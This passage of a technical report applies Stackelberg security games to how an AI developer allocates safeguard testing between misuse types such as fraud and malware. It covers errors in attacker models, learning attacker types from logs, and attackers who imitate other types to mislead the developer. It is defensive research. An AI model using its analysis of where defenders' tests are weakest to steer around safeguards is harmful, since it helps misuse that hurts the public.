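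An evaluator that is unsure of *p* can plan with its expected value. If it thinks 0.75 and 0.95 are equally likely, it can plan as if *p* were 0.85, because the loss from each plan is linear in *p*. Other methods become useful when the evaluator can't say how likely each value is, or when it cares more about avoiding a very bad result than about the average.

### Wrong payoffs

Suppose *p* really is 0.95 and the evaluator sets *x* at 0.66, just below the opportunists' switching point of 2/3. It expects to lose 0.98. But if malware is worth 2.1 to an opportunist instead of 2, the switching point is 4/6.1, or 0.656. All the opportunists then attack malware, and this 5% error in one payoff raises the loss to 6.6, nearly seven times what the evaluator expected. An error of the same size in the other direction does no harm, because it moves the switching point up to 0.678.

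Errors in the evaluator's damage estimates have milder effects. If an open malware flaw does damage of 12 instead of 10, the loss at *x* = 2/3 rises from 0.97 to 1.03. The attackers' payoffs cause jumps in the loss because they determine which target an attacker picks.

An evaluator can also have the right average payoffs but be wrong about how attackers feel about risk. At *x* = 2/3, an opportunist has a one in three chance of gaining 4 from fraud and a two in three chance of gaining 2 from malware. The averages are equal, but an opportunist who dislikes risk will choose malware because it is safer. At *x* = 1/4, disliking risk helps the evaluator, because a cautious specialist picks a three in four chance of gaining 1 from fraud over a one in four chance of gaining 3 from malware.

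Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, gives each player its own attitude to risk. The risks come from events that neither side controls, not from the random draw that selects the defender's patrol. In experiments with data from Lobéké National Park, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the defender's best patrols changed accordingly.

### Attackers nobody listed

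Suppose a share *s* of attackers want only malware, and the evaluator doesn't know about them. Of the other attackers, 95% are opportunists, as before.

| Chance of probing fraud | Expected loss | Best when *s* is |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.97 + 5.70*s* | below about 11% |
| 1/4 | 1.5 + *s* | between about 11% and 17% |
| 0 | 2 − 2*s* | above about 17% |

If the missing type makes up more than about 11% of attackers, 2/3 is a worse choice than 1/4. Above about 17%, the evaluator should always probe malware instead of randomising.

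The evaluator can't discover a missing attacker type by checking its figures more carefully, because its value of *p* may be right for the attackers it knows about. It may not find the missing type in records of past misuse either.

### Attackers who come and go

The evaluator's plan can also change who attacks. Suppose each attempt reduces any attacker's payoff by 1, through lost time or accounts, and 70% of potential attackers are opportunists. At *x* = 1/4, a specialist can gain at most 0.75 on average before that loss, so specialists stay away. The developer then catches only opportunists. If it uses its records as the prior, it will conclude that all attackers are opportunists and move to *x* = 2/3.

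Malware is now worth 2 to a specialist, so the specialists come back. The average loss per potential attacker rises from 1.05 to 2.47. The next set of records shows 30% specialists, so the evaluator goes back to 1/4. The specialists leave again, and the cycle repeats.

The evaluator can break this cycle by estimating the types of everyone who might attack, not only those who do, and by including "stay away" among each type's options. The usual method then gives *x* = 1/3, which is just low enough to keep the specialists away. The loss is 0.93, lower than at either of the two values the evaluator was moving between.

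A Bayesian Stackelberg game works only if the evaluator knows who the potential attackers are. If a new model is much better at writing malware, it may attract people who had no use for the old one. Some fraudsters may learn that malware pays better and change type. The evaluator would then need to predict how the prior will change, and a table of fixed types does not contain that information.

### Why the best odds leave no room for error

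The small payoff error did so much harm because the evaluator's best odds are almost exactly where the opportunist changes target. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows that most games with a random best commitment have this problem. It calls a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the leader's odds that gives the leader a lower payoff.

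Bulinski and colleagues consider a game with a single follower, whose payoffs can be anything, and a leader whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. They prove that, with probability 1, the leader has only one best commitment, which is either a single fixed action or an unstable random mix of actions. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a best commitment to a fixed action is stable with probability 1.

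In the proof, the leader's optimal strategy lies at a corner of one of the best-response regions described earlier. If that strategy is random, two regions meet at the corner, so the follower is indifferent between two responses. With random payoffs, those responses almost never give the leader the same payoff, so the tie can hurt the leader. In a zero-sum game the tie is harmless, because the leader is indifferent whenever the follower is.

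The leader's possible loss from a tie is also unlikely to be tiny. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −*W* and *W*, the probability that its best commitment is a random mix and that it could lose at most Δ from the tie is no more than a constant times Δ/*W*. In the fraud example with *p* = 0.95, the evaluator loses 0.97 at *x* = 2/3 if opportunists break the tie in its favour and 6.67 if they don't.

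Random commitments are still useful despite this. Von Stengel and Zamir had already shown that in almost all games a leader can get as close as it likes to the best payoff without relying on the follower to break ties in its favor. But the closer the commitment is to a tie, the smaller the error that can lead the follower to choose a response that is worse for the leader.

A small change in the leader's odds doesn't always help, either. Sinha gives a game in which the leader wants the follower to choose evenly between two actions. The follower is willing to do so at one set of odds but strictly prefers one action at any nearby odds. Bulinski and colleagues point to a similar difficulty in security games that restrict where the guards can go.

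The theorem applies to almost all payoff tables, but those in security games follow a pattern in which an attack on an unguarded vault does the defender the same harm wherever the guard is. With three or more targets, games with this pattern are a vanishingly small fraction of all games, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. It also does not cover games with several attacker types. Even so, the fraud example has the instability that the theorem describes.

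Attackers who learn the odds by watching are another source of error. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) found that they misjudge the best mix often enough to hurt the leader. If the evaluator plays *x* = 2/3, an opportunist who counts past draws has about an even chance of estimating *x* above 2/3 and attacking malware, even after many draws. At *x* = 0.6, the chance of this mistake is 25% after 20 draws and about 3% after 200.

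### Leaving a margin

Bulinski and colleagues recommend that leaders choose their odds by more cautious rules. One rule they discuss, from *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023), assumes that the follower may choose any response whose payoff is within *δ* of the best, and will choose whichever of these is worst for the leader. The leader doesn't need to know whether the follower is careless, is misinformed about the odds, or has payoffs slightly different from those in the model.

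To find such odds, the leader can mix its usual best commitment with one that makes the desired response much more attractive. If all attackers are opportunists, the usual best commitment is *x* = 2/3. Always probing malware (*x* = 0) makes fraud better than malware for them by 4, because only fraud is then open. Using the first commitment 90% of the time and the second 10% gives *x* = 0.6, which makes fraud better by 0.4.

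The loss rises from 0.67 to 0.80, or from 0.97 to 1.06 if 5% of attackers are specialists. In return, opportunists still choose fraud even if malware is worth up to 2.67 to them instead of 2. The increase is small compared with the loss of more than 5 that misjudging that value could otherwise cause.

Gan and colleagues prove a general limit on how much the leader loses by using the margin *δ*. For each follower action, there are odds that make the follower prefer it to every alternative by the largest possible gap, and Δ is the smallest of these gaps. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and *δ* is smaller than Δ, the leader loses at most *δ*/Δ. The limit is loose in the fraud example, where it allows an extra loss of up to 2 but the actual extra loss is 0.13.

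Ignoring the follower's payoffs and assuming the worst possible response is a poor substitute for a robust commitment. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which this approach and the usual best commitment each fall short of the robust commitment by at least a quarter of the payoff scale.

### Ranges instead of exact payoffs

An evaluator might be willing to say that malware is worth between 1.8 and 2.2 to an opportunist, but not that it is worth exactly 2. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, let the defender give a range for each attacker payoff. Their method judges a plan as follows:

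1. For each target, find the lowest and highest gain that the attacker could expect.
2. Take the largest of the lowest gains. The attacker can always get at least this much.
3. List every target whose highest gain is at least as large. The attacker might choose any of them.
4. Assume that it chooses the one on the list that is worst for the defender.

Suppose all attackers are opportunists and the evaluator's estimates of their gains, 4 and 2, could each be wrong by 10%. Fraud is then worth at least 3.6(1 − *x*) to them, and malware at most 2.2*x*, so they are sure to prefer fraud when *x* is below about 0.62. At that threshold, the evaluator's loss is about 0.76. Wider error ranges lower the threshold further.

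| Possible error in each gain | Highest safe *x* | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| More than about 82% | 0.17 | 1.67 |

In the last row, malware stays on the list, and the evaluator makes an attack on either target equally costly to itself.

For a larger game, the method starts with a trial payoff the defender might be able to guarantee. It then finds the least coverage each target needs, either to keep the defender's payoff from an attack there at or above the trial value or to make the attacker prefer another target. If the total is more than the defender has, the trial value is too high. The method keeps narrowing the range of trial values until it is close to the best payoff the defender can guarantee. It solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact method needed for 300 targets.

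In tests on 200 random games, Kiekintveld and colleagues found that planning for ranges of attacker payoffs lowered the defender's payoff only slightly when the attacker's payoffs were as expected, and improved the worst case. In further tests, attackers' payoffs varied randomly around an average. A defender who treated the averages as exact did badly every time, while the range method was always close to the best alternative and sometimes beat it. However, they tried eight range widths and reported the best for each setting. An evaluator would have to choose the width itself, perhaps by running its own simulations.

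The method includes BRASS, an earlier approach by Pita and colleagues, as a special case. BRASS allows for attackers choosing any target that is nearly as good as their best, much as Gan and colleagues do. Finding a nearly optimal plan of that kind is NP-hard in general games, and Bulinski and colleagues warn that such methods don't scale. But the range method quickly handles simple security games with one attacker type.

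### Planning for the worst mix of attackers

If the evaluator knows the types but not their probabilities, it can plan for the worst possible prior. This is the same as planning for the worst type, as Letchford and colleagues note, because an average over types can't be worse than the worst of them. In the fraud example this gives *x* = 1/4, or slightly less if the evaluator doesn't want to rely on specialists breaking their tie in its favour.

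This approach assumes that the worst type appears after the evaluator has chosen its odds but before the draw. The evaluator is therefore guaranteed to lose no more than 1.5 per attacker, even if the mix of attackers changes in response to the plan.

Planning for the worst case ignores what the evaluator knows about the probabilities. If 95% of attackers are opportunists, the worst-case plan gives a loss of 1.5 when 0.97 was possible. *Computing the optimal distributionally-robust strategy to commit to* (Ananthanarayanan and Kroer, 2022) proposes that the evaluator list a set of plausible priors and plan for the worst of them. This is the ordinary Bayesian game if the set contains only one prior, and the pure worst case if it contains every possible prior.

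In the fraud example, the evaluator only needs to consider the lowest plausible *p*. If it is confident that *p* is between 0.8 and 0.95, it should plan for 0.8 and choose 1/4. If it is confident that *p* is at least 0.9, it can choose 2/3 and lose at most 1.27.

Ananthanarayanan and Kroer define the set as all distributions within a certain distance of a best estimate, so a larger distance means a more cautious plan. Their main experiments measured computing time, which rose steeply with the number of types in the best estimate. The experiments didn't measure how much the caution reduced the payoff, so they are little help in choosing the distance.

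None of these methods protects against a type that the evaluator left out. A malware-only attacker would cause a loss of 2.5 at *x* = 1/4, instead of 1.5. To protect against every possible type, the evaluator has to make its loss the same whichever target an attacker chooses. That requires 2(1 − *x*) = 10*x*, so *x* is 1/6 and the loss is always 1.67.

Here is how five plans do when the evaluator's assumptions are wrong in different ways.

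| Chance of probing fraud | *p* = 0.70 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.95, malware worth 2.1 to opportunists | *p* = 0.95 among 80%, other 20% want only malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 1/6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1/4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 2.36 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 2.05 |
| 2/3 | 2.47 | 0.97 | 6.67 | 2.11 |

An evaluator that trusts its list of types and its value of *p*, but not its payoffs, should choose something like 0.6. One that distrusts its value of *p* should choose 1/4. The plan at 1/6 needs no information about attackers, although it still depends on the damage estimates and on probes that work. Knowing the attackers well can improve on 1.67 by 0.17 if *p* is 0.70 and by 0.70 if *p* is 0.95. An evaluator could use figures like these to decide how much to spend on studying attackers.

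### Many slightly different attackers

Real opportunists would not all value malware at 2. Suppose their values are spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, with *p* still at 0.95. If the evaluator plans for the average opportunist and tests fraud with probability 2/3, half of the opportunists attack malware and the loss is 3.82. The best probability is about 0.615, where even the opportunists who value malware most choose fraud and the loss is 1.04. In this case, an evaluator that knew only the range would choose the same probability.

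In more complex cases, the best plan may let a few unusual attackers go to the more harmful target. Yin and Tambe (2012), in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty*, find such plans by drawing many possible attackers from the distribution, treating each as an equally likely type, and solving the resulting Bayesian game.

This requires an algorithm that can handle many types. Yin and Tambe's HUNTER solved random games with 50 types and five actions for each side in about 18 seconds on average, while DOBSS could not solve one in an hour. With 200 types, HUNTER took about 19 minutes. It is fast because it quickly finds tight bounds on how good a solution each branch of the search could contain, so it examines only a few thousand branches.

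Yin and Tambe compared HUNTER with BRASS and RECON, two methods that plan for the worst case. In 30 random games with five targets, the defender's actual coverage could differ from its plan by up to ten percentage points, and the attacker could misjudge that actual coverage by up to another ten. With 100 samples, HUNTER scored higher than both methods in every game, by an average of 0.9 over BRASS and 0.8 over RECON, both of which averaged about −5 on a payoff scale from −100 to 100.

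A defender who plans for the worst case gives up that advantage when the distribution of errors is known. Yin and Tambe tested each plan on errors from the same distribution that HUNTER had sampled, so the result does not show what happens when that distribution is wrong.

Evaluators would seldom have such a distribution. Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe note in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2011) that security models get their payoffs from expert analysis and historical data. An expert may be able to give a plausible range for what malware is worth to a criminal, but would often be guessing at the shape of the distribution within that range.

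### Testing only against the strongest attacker

An evaluator could avoid most of these estimates by testing only against the strongest plausible attacker. A safeguard that can withstand an expert with months to spend should also withstand a novice who knows less and gives up sooner, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how many experts there are. The results also stay valid if novices become more capable, for example because an expert publishes a jailbreak or someone releases a better attack agent.

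The argument works when attackers differ only in skill, but when they want different things, it is not clear who the strongest attacker is. In the fraud example, the most damaging attacker wants only malware. An evaluator that planned for this attacker alone would always probe malware. Both listed types would then attack fraud, and the evaluator would lose 2, more than it would lose at 1/4. Letchford and colleagues note more generally that the worst type depends on the odds the leader chooses, so planning for one fixed attacker is not the same as planning for the worst case.

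The evaluator could instead assume an attacker who will use any flaw for any purpose. Every open flaw then counts as a failure, which is a reasonable standard if the evaluator can close them all. If it can't, the standard gives it no reason to close malware flaws before fraud flaws. Once it adds estimates of the damage from each, it is solving a game again, and the solution against an attacker who always does the most damage is *x* = 1/6.

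A high standard also uses up the available hours faster. Suppose there are ten equally harmful kinds of misuse, and securing one takes 100 hours against novices or 1,000 hours against everyone. With 1,000 hours, the evaluator can secure one kind against everyone or all ten against novices only. If novices cause 90% of the harm, the first option prevents at most 10% of the total, while the second prevents 90%. But if experts' methods reach novices within a week of release, the second option will prevent very little harm.

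The evaluator can combine the two approaches by using the strongest plausible attacker to decide how hard to test a given target, at least where one success would be catastrophic or where jailbreaks spread quickly. For example, it can set a minimum coverage for biological weapons and use the game to divide the remaining hours. It then doesn't need to estimate the ratio of novices to experts for those targets, but it still has to estimate how many attackers want each kind of misuse.

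## Learning the types from attacks, and attackers who mislead the learner

An evaluator that doesn't know how many attackers want each kind of misuse can try to learn this from their attacks. Game theorists model this as a repeated game. In each round, the evaluator commits to its odds, an attacker makes its best response, and the evaluator uses what it observed to choose its next odds. How fast it learns depends on what it knows at the start and what it sees after each attack. Attackers who realise the evaluator is learning from them can also mislead it.

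### What a regret bound promises

Regret is the evaluator's total loss minus the loss it would have had by playing the best fixed odds in every round. Suppose 95% of attackers in the fraud and malware example are opportunists. With the best odds, *x* = 2/3, the evaluator loses 0.97 per attack. If it plays 1/4 for the first 100 attacks, it loses 1.5 per attack, and its total regret reaches about 53. If it then switches to 2/3 for good, its total regret stays there, so its average regret falls from 0.53 per attack after 100 attacks to 0.005 after 10,000.

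Researchers call an algorithm "no-regret" if its average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds, *T*, increases, though its total regret can still grow. Many algorithms have a total regret that grows with √*T*, so if the evaluator runs 100 times as many rounds, the total becomes ten times larger and the average ten times smaller.

Most published bounds leave out constants, which matter a lot when there are few rounds. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives an explicit bound for an evaluator that knows the possible types and sees which type attacked. With *k* types and payoffs between 0 and 1, the evaluator's average regret over *T* rounds is at most 2√(*k*/*T*). The fraud example has two types and losses of up to 10, so the bound is 20√(2/*T*).

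| Attacks observed | Limit on average regret |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6.32 |
| 100 | 2.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 |

An evaluator that always plays 1/4 loses only 0.53 more per attack than it would with the best odds. The bound guarantees that a learner will do better than this only after about 2,800 attacks. But the bound covers the worst case, and learning is often much faster.

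### Known attackers who arrive in any order

In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) study an evaluator that knows the payoffs of every possible attacker type but not which types will come, or when. An adversary fixes the sequence of attackers in advance. The evaluator tries to do almost as well as the best fixed odds would have done against that sequence.

The proof reduces the infinitely many possible odds to a short list of points at or very near the corners of best-response regions, such as 1/4 and 2/3 in the fraud example. If the learner sees each attacker's type, it can calculate what every point on the list would have lost, including those it didn't play. A standard learning algorithm can then favour the points with the lowest losses so far, and total regret grows with √*T*.

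With action feedback, the evaluator sees only which target the attacker chose, and at some odds this doesn't reveal the attacker's type. When *x* is just below 1/4, opportunists and specialists both attack fraud, so the evaluator learns nothing about the mix, however many attacks it sees. When *x* is between 1/4 and 2/3, the two types attack different targets, so the target reveals the type. But if 70% of attackers are opportunists, playing 1/2 to learn the types raises the evaluator's loss from 1.5 to 2.2 per round.

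Balcan and colleagues' algorithm divides time into blocks and plays informative odds in a few randomly chosen rounds of each. It uses the targets attacked in those rounds to estimate how common each type was in the block, and then to estimate the loss of every point on the list. More blocks improve learning but require more informative rounds, which add to the regret. With the best number of blocks, regret grows with *T*^(2/3). Over a million rounds, *T*^(2/3) is 10,000 and √*T* is 1,000, again ignoring constants.

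Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later closed this gap in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*. Their algorithm achieves √*T* regret for a defender that sees only the combined result of all the attacks in a round, even when the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits change from round to round. It directly estimates the payoff of each defence from trials of a few basic defences, without identifying the attackers. The paper also includes a proof that no algorithm can improve on √*T* in general.

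In all these results, the evaluator has a complete list of types. Balcan and colleagues construct a game in which a defender without a short list of types does badly forever, even if it learns every attacker's type. The defender has one guard and three targets. It loses 1 if anyone attacks target 1 or 3, and nothing if they attack target 2. The first attacker picks target 2 only if the probability of guarding target 1 lies in a certain half of the range from 0 to 1. The next attacker picks target 2 only if that probability lies in a certain half of that half, and so on. A coin toss decides which half each time.

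The defender can only guess, so in half the rounds, on average, it loses 1. With hindsight, a probability inside the last and smallest interval would have avoided a loss against every attacker, so the regret is *T*/2. After ten attackers, this interval is less than a thousandth as wide as the full range. Real attackers are unlikely to follow this pattern, but the example rules out any guarantee that covers every possible attacker.

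### Known payoffs, unknown frequencies

Learning is simpler if each attacker is an independent draw from a fixed mix of types. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the leader knows every type's payoffs but not how common each type is. If the leader learns each attacker's type after the attack (type feedback), it can play the mixed strategy that would have done best against all the attackers so far.

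In the fraud example, this means counting opportunists and choosing 2/3 if they make up more than about 86%. If their true share is 95%, the evaluator has an 8% chance of getting this wrong after 20 attacks and a 1% chance after 50. If their true share is 85%, the evaluator may need thousands of attacks to be sure whether it is above or below 86%, but until then the wrong plan increases the loss by only 0.07 per attack.

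The same trade-off explains why √*T* appears so often. An evaluator needs about 1/*d*² attacks to notice that one plan is better than another by an amount *d*. In the worst case, the plans differ by about 1/√*T*, which is just too small to notice in *T* rounds, and losing that much in every round adds up to √*T*. Personnat and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order, which holds even for a leader that sees types.

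With one attacker per round and *K* types, their regret bound grows with √(*KT*) under type feedback and with *K*√*T* log *T* under action feedback. They also give an action-feedback algorithm that treats each best-response region as a separate option. It scores each region by its estimated payoff plus an allowance for uncertainty, and plays the region with the highest score. A region the leader has seldom tried keeps a large allowance, so an evaluator using this method would not stay at 1/4 forever merely because it started there. But it has to try every region at least once, including the one above 2/3, where the evaluator loses at least 6.67 on average from a single attack.

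### Unknown payoffs

In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues drop the remaining assumption, so the leader knows neither how common the types are nor what they want. They prove that with action feedback there are games in which every algorithm's regret grows exponentially with *L*, the number of bits needed to write down an attacker's payoff. They give the order as 2^(2*L*), which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 32-bit payoffs. That figure is doubtful because their proof divides the exponent by a constant that the final formula leaves out, but any exponential growth would make learning impractical in these games.

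In the proof, the leader has three actions, so its possible odds form a triangle, which Bollini and colleagues divide into a huge number of tiny triangles. There are three equally common types of attacker. Inside one special tiny triangle, all of them choose the only response that is worth anything to the leader. At any point outside the special triangle, each type chooses a different one of three worthless responses. The leader therefore sees each of these a third of the time wherever it looks outside the special triangle, and gets no hint of where to look next. Each try rules out at most six tiny triangles. If there are a million of them, after 40,000 tries the leader still has at least a 76% chance of having found nothing.

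With type feedback, the disguise no longer works, because the leader knows which type made each response. The leader can then tell which side of the special triangle it is on and quickly close in on the triangle.

These games are artificial, and learning the types is much easier in the fraud example. There, each type switches from fraud to malware at its own value of *x*, so the share of attacks on malware can only rise as *x* rises. An evaluator that knew nothing about payoffs and saw only which targets were attacked could still look for jumps in that share. With many targets and types, it would have no such simple pattern to look for.

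When the leader does see types, Bollini and colleagues' algorithm achieves regret of order √*T*. It works in stages, called epochs, and halves its margin of error, *ε*, after each one. An epoch has three steps:

1. **Count the types.** The leader plays one set of odds for a number of rounds proportional to 1/*ε*² and records how often each type appears. It sets aside types that are still too rare to study.
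2. **Map their responses.** For each type it has newly decided to study, it tries different odds to find where the type's best response changes. It has to repeat each trial until that type turns up.
3. **Discard poor odds.** It estimates the payoff from all the remaining odds and drops those that are clearly worse than the best. The next epoch uses only what is left.

Later epochs take longer but use only odds that are close to the best, which keeps the total regret down.

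With five types and a 1% chance of error per epoch, the counting step takes about 86 rounds in the first epoch, 345 in the second and 1,382 in the third. Even in the third epoch, the algorithm starts to learn about a type only if it makes up at least 10% of the attackers counted. This threshold is sensible if rare types can do only limited damage, but in AI misuse the rarest type may do the most. The payoff scale causes a similar problem. If harm is scored from 0 to 1 and a biological attack scores 1, an average error of 0.01 may be larger than all the harm from ordinary fraud.

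The number of rounds also grows exponentially with the number of leader actions. For one specialist team, 18 kinds of misuse and five attacker types, the formula for the mapping step gives more than 10⁷⁰ rounds. Bollini and colleagues note that some exponential growth is unavoidable in general Stackelberg games, even with a single type. Security games have a simpler structure that might reduce this growth, but the bound doesn't take it into account.

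### What an AI developer can observe

A developer's logs mostly provide action feedback. They contain what people asked for but not who they were or what they wanted most, so the developer has to infer types. An investigation may link an account to a known criminal group. Clustering, which groups accounts that behave alike, can suggest which accounts belong together. But clustering accounts by the misuse they attempted only sorts actions, and it will put opportunists and specialists who both attempt fraud in the same cluster. To separate them, the developer has to use other signs, such as tools, working hours or payment details.

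Mistakes in these labels do not average out. Suppose 95% of attackers are opportunists and investigators mislabel 10% of each type. Opportunists will then make up 86.0% of the labels, just below the 86.1% at which the evaluator should switch to 2/3. With enough data, the evaluator will become certain of the wrong plan. It can correct the share if it knows the error rate, which it could estimate, for example, from cases where the police later identified the attacker.

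Verified access provides information about a user before any attack. In November 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Few attackers will apply under their own names, so verification is better at identifying people who are not attackers. This is still useful because a security researcher's requests for malware look much like a specialist attacker's, and moving researchers to a separate service removes their requests from the sample. It also lets a developer use different safeguards for different groups.

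Getting enough comparable rounds is a harder problem. If each release counts as a round, a developer that releases every three months gets only 20 rounds in five years, and the bound in the table above is still 6.32 after 20 rounds. Counting each attack as a round may give thousands, but nearly all of them are responses to the same few allocations. With correct labels and a fair sample, the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned in about a year would be enough to estimate a 95% share to within about 1.5 percentage points, but they would provide little evidence of what the people behind them would do under an allocation that the developer never tried.

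The sample of observed attacks is also biased, because careful attackers escape notice more often than careless ones. Attackers who can test the released model respond to the flaws they find in it, while these theorems assume they respond to the probability that the defender covers each target.

Attackers also change, which makes low regret a weak standard. Suppose 500 opportunists attack, followed by 500 specialists. The best fixed odds are 1/4, with a loss of 1.5 per attack. An evaluator that played 2/3 against the opportunists and 1/4 against the specialists would lose 1.08 per attack. So an evaluator that only matched the loss of the best fixed odds would have no regret, yet lose 0.42 more per attack than it needed to.

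A developer can learn something from even a few releases if it can identify types and attackers respond to its odds. Suppose it probes fraud with probability 0.6 and malware with probability 0.4, and opportunists still attack fraud. Then 0.4 times the value of fraud to them is at least 0.6 times the value of malware, so malware is worth at most two thirds as much to them as fraud. If the developer sets *x* to the middle of the remaining range each time, four releases narrow the switching point to a sixteenth of the scale. But a trial above the switching point sends opportunists to malware, so a cautious developer would start low and raise *x* in small steps.

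Balcan and colleagues note that one standard algorithm changes its odds only about once every √*T* rounds, which gives attackers time to notice each change. Over 10,000 attacks, it would make roughly 100 changes, which is too many for model releases but feasible for filter updates. Their action-feedback algorithm needs to check only one target at a time for attacks. A developer with few investigators could likewise pick one kind of misuse in each of several random weeks and search the logs for it thoroughly.

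### How an attacker gains by imitating another type

So far, every attacker has chosen its best response to the current odds without thinking about later rounds, but a patient attacker might do otherwise. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can profit by behaving like a different type until the defender adopts the best odds against that type.

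Suppose the evaluator in the fraud example faces one long-lived group. The evaluator tries various odds, watches what the group attacks, and then settles on the best odds against the type it thinks it has found. An opportunist that doesn't disguise its type ends up facing *x* = 2/3 and gains 1.33 per round from fraud.

Now suppose the opportunist imitates a specialist. When the evaluator tries *x* = 1/2, the opportunist attacks malware, as a specialist would, and gains 1 instead of the 2 it would gain from fraud. The evaluator concludes that it faces a specialist and sets *x* = 1/4. A specialist is willing to attack fraud at that value, so the opportunist can do the same without revealing its type, and gains 3 per round. It gives up 10 over ten rounds of pretence and recovers that in six rounds. The evaluator now loses 1.5 per round instead of 0.67, in addition to the damage from the malware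 attacks during the pretence.

A specialist would not want to imitate an opportunist in this way, because it would face *x* = 2/3 and have to attack fraud, gaining 0.33 instead of 0.75.

Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker able to imitate any type can always do best by leading the defender to its worst-case plan. In the fraud example, the opportunist would imitate an attacker whose gains equal the evaluator's losses, 2 from fraud and 10 from malware. The evaluator would settle on 1/6, and the opportunist would gain 3.33 from fraud. The evaluator could have calculated 1/6 without knowing anything about attackers, so it would have gained nothing from learning about them.

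A no-regret algorithm doesn't prevent this because, as *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) explains, it finds the leader's best action given how the follower has chosen to respond. If opportunists always behave like specialists, 1/4 is the best plan against the behaviour the evaluator sees. The evaluator then has no regret, but it still loses more than twice what it would lose to honest opportunists.

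A lone attacker among thousands has little reason to pretend, because it would do all the work while the other opportunists shared the gain. A group with many accounts has more reason to. Suppose a developer counts 1,000 attackers, of whom 950 are opportunists. A group could open 104 extra accounts that ask for malware, which would push the opportunists' share below 86.1% and move the evaluator from 2/3 to 1/4. Meanwhile, the group's real accounts could carry on with fraud. These decoys are easy to create because a request takes almost no money or effort. The developer could make them harder to create by giving more weight to accounts that have spent real money or weeks of effort.

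### Making imitation unprofitable

As a remedy, Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy, a rule that sets the odds it will play for each type it might identify. The attacker knows the policy and chooses which type to imitate. The defender can therefore choose odds that make imitation unattractive, even if they are not the best odds against the type it has identified.

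In the fraud example, the evaluator can keep 2/3 for opportunists but play just over 1/4 against apparent specialists. A specialist then prefers malware, so an opportunist that wants to pass for one has to attack malware too. Doing so gains it only 0.5, compared with 1.33 from being honest. But the evaluator then loses 2.5 against real specialists instead of 1.5. If the group is an opportunist with probability *p*, the average losses after the learning period are as follows.

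| Evaluator's approach | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Same odds for both types, no learning | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| Best odds for each type, honest attackers | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Best odds for each type, opportunists imitate specialists | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Policy that makes imitation unprofitable | 1.22 | 0.76 |

If 95% of groups are opportunists, an evaluator that learns naively does much worse than one that never learns, while the policy recovers most of the benefit of learning.

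*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows that the best policy is never worse than the best single commitment, because the leader can always prescribe the same odds for every type, and then nobody gains by lying. It also shows that drawing the prescribed odds at random can help. Here, the evaluator could play just below 1/4 against a third of apparent specialists and just above it against the rest. An imitator would expect a payoff of 3 a third of the time and 0.5 otherwise, or 1.33 on average, which is no more than it would get by being honest. The evaluator's loss would fall to 1.12 for *p* = 0.7 and 0.74 for *p* = 0.95.

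Finding even a roughly optimal policy is NP-hard in general games with many types, but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of types. For security games, Gan, Guo and colleagues have a fast method that maximises a worst-case measure. For each type, they divide the defender's payoff under the policy by its payoff against an honest attacker, then take the lowest ratio. They also offer a simpler rule for a defender with no list of types. It keeps the usual odds but uses the quantal response formula to randomise which target the defender steers the attacker towards, among those the attacker finds equally good.

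They tested both methods on random games, some with 100 types, 50 targets and 10 guards. When all the types were random, ignoring deception did little harm, so the new policies barely helped. Adding a single type whose gains mirrored the defender's losses gave every other type a reason to imitate it, and a defender that ignored deception then did much worse. The best policy often recovered nearly all of the payoff available against honest attackers, and the simpler rule usually did better than ignoring deception but worse than the best policy. A cautious AI evaluator might well add such a type to represent the most damaging attacker. If it then learned without accounting for deception, every other attacker could benefit from imitating that type.

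These policies assume that an imitator keeps acting like the type it imitates. An opportunist that has passed for a specialist could still attack fraud when *x* is just above 1/4, and gain 3. Gan and colleagues leave this out because the defender would notice the change. A developer might not notice it, and an attacker who needs only one success may not care. The developer must also be able to treat attackers differently, for example through account restrictions or verified access. If it faces many groups at once and every user gets the same model with the same safeguards, it can't set separate odds for each type.

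### Limiting what deception can achieve

The imitating opportunist knew how the evaluator would react, but attackers may not need to know this at the start. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* that a follower who doesn't know the leader's payoffs can still learn the best way to manipulate it. The follower pretends to have various preferences and watches how the leader's commitment changes. The number of trials needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game. If an AI developer changes its allocation once per release, even a few trials could take years.

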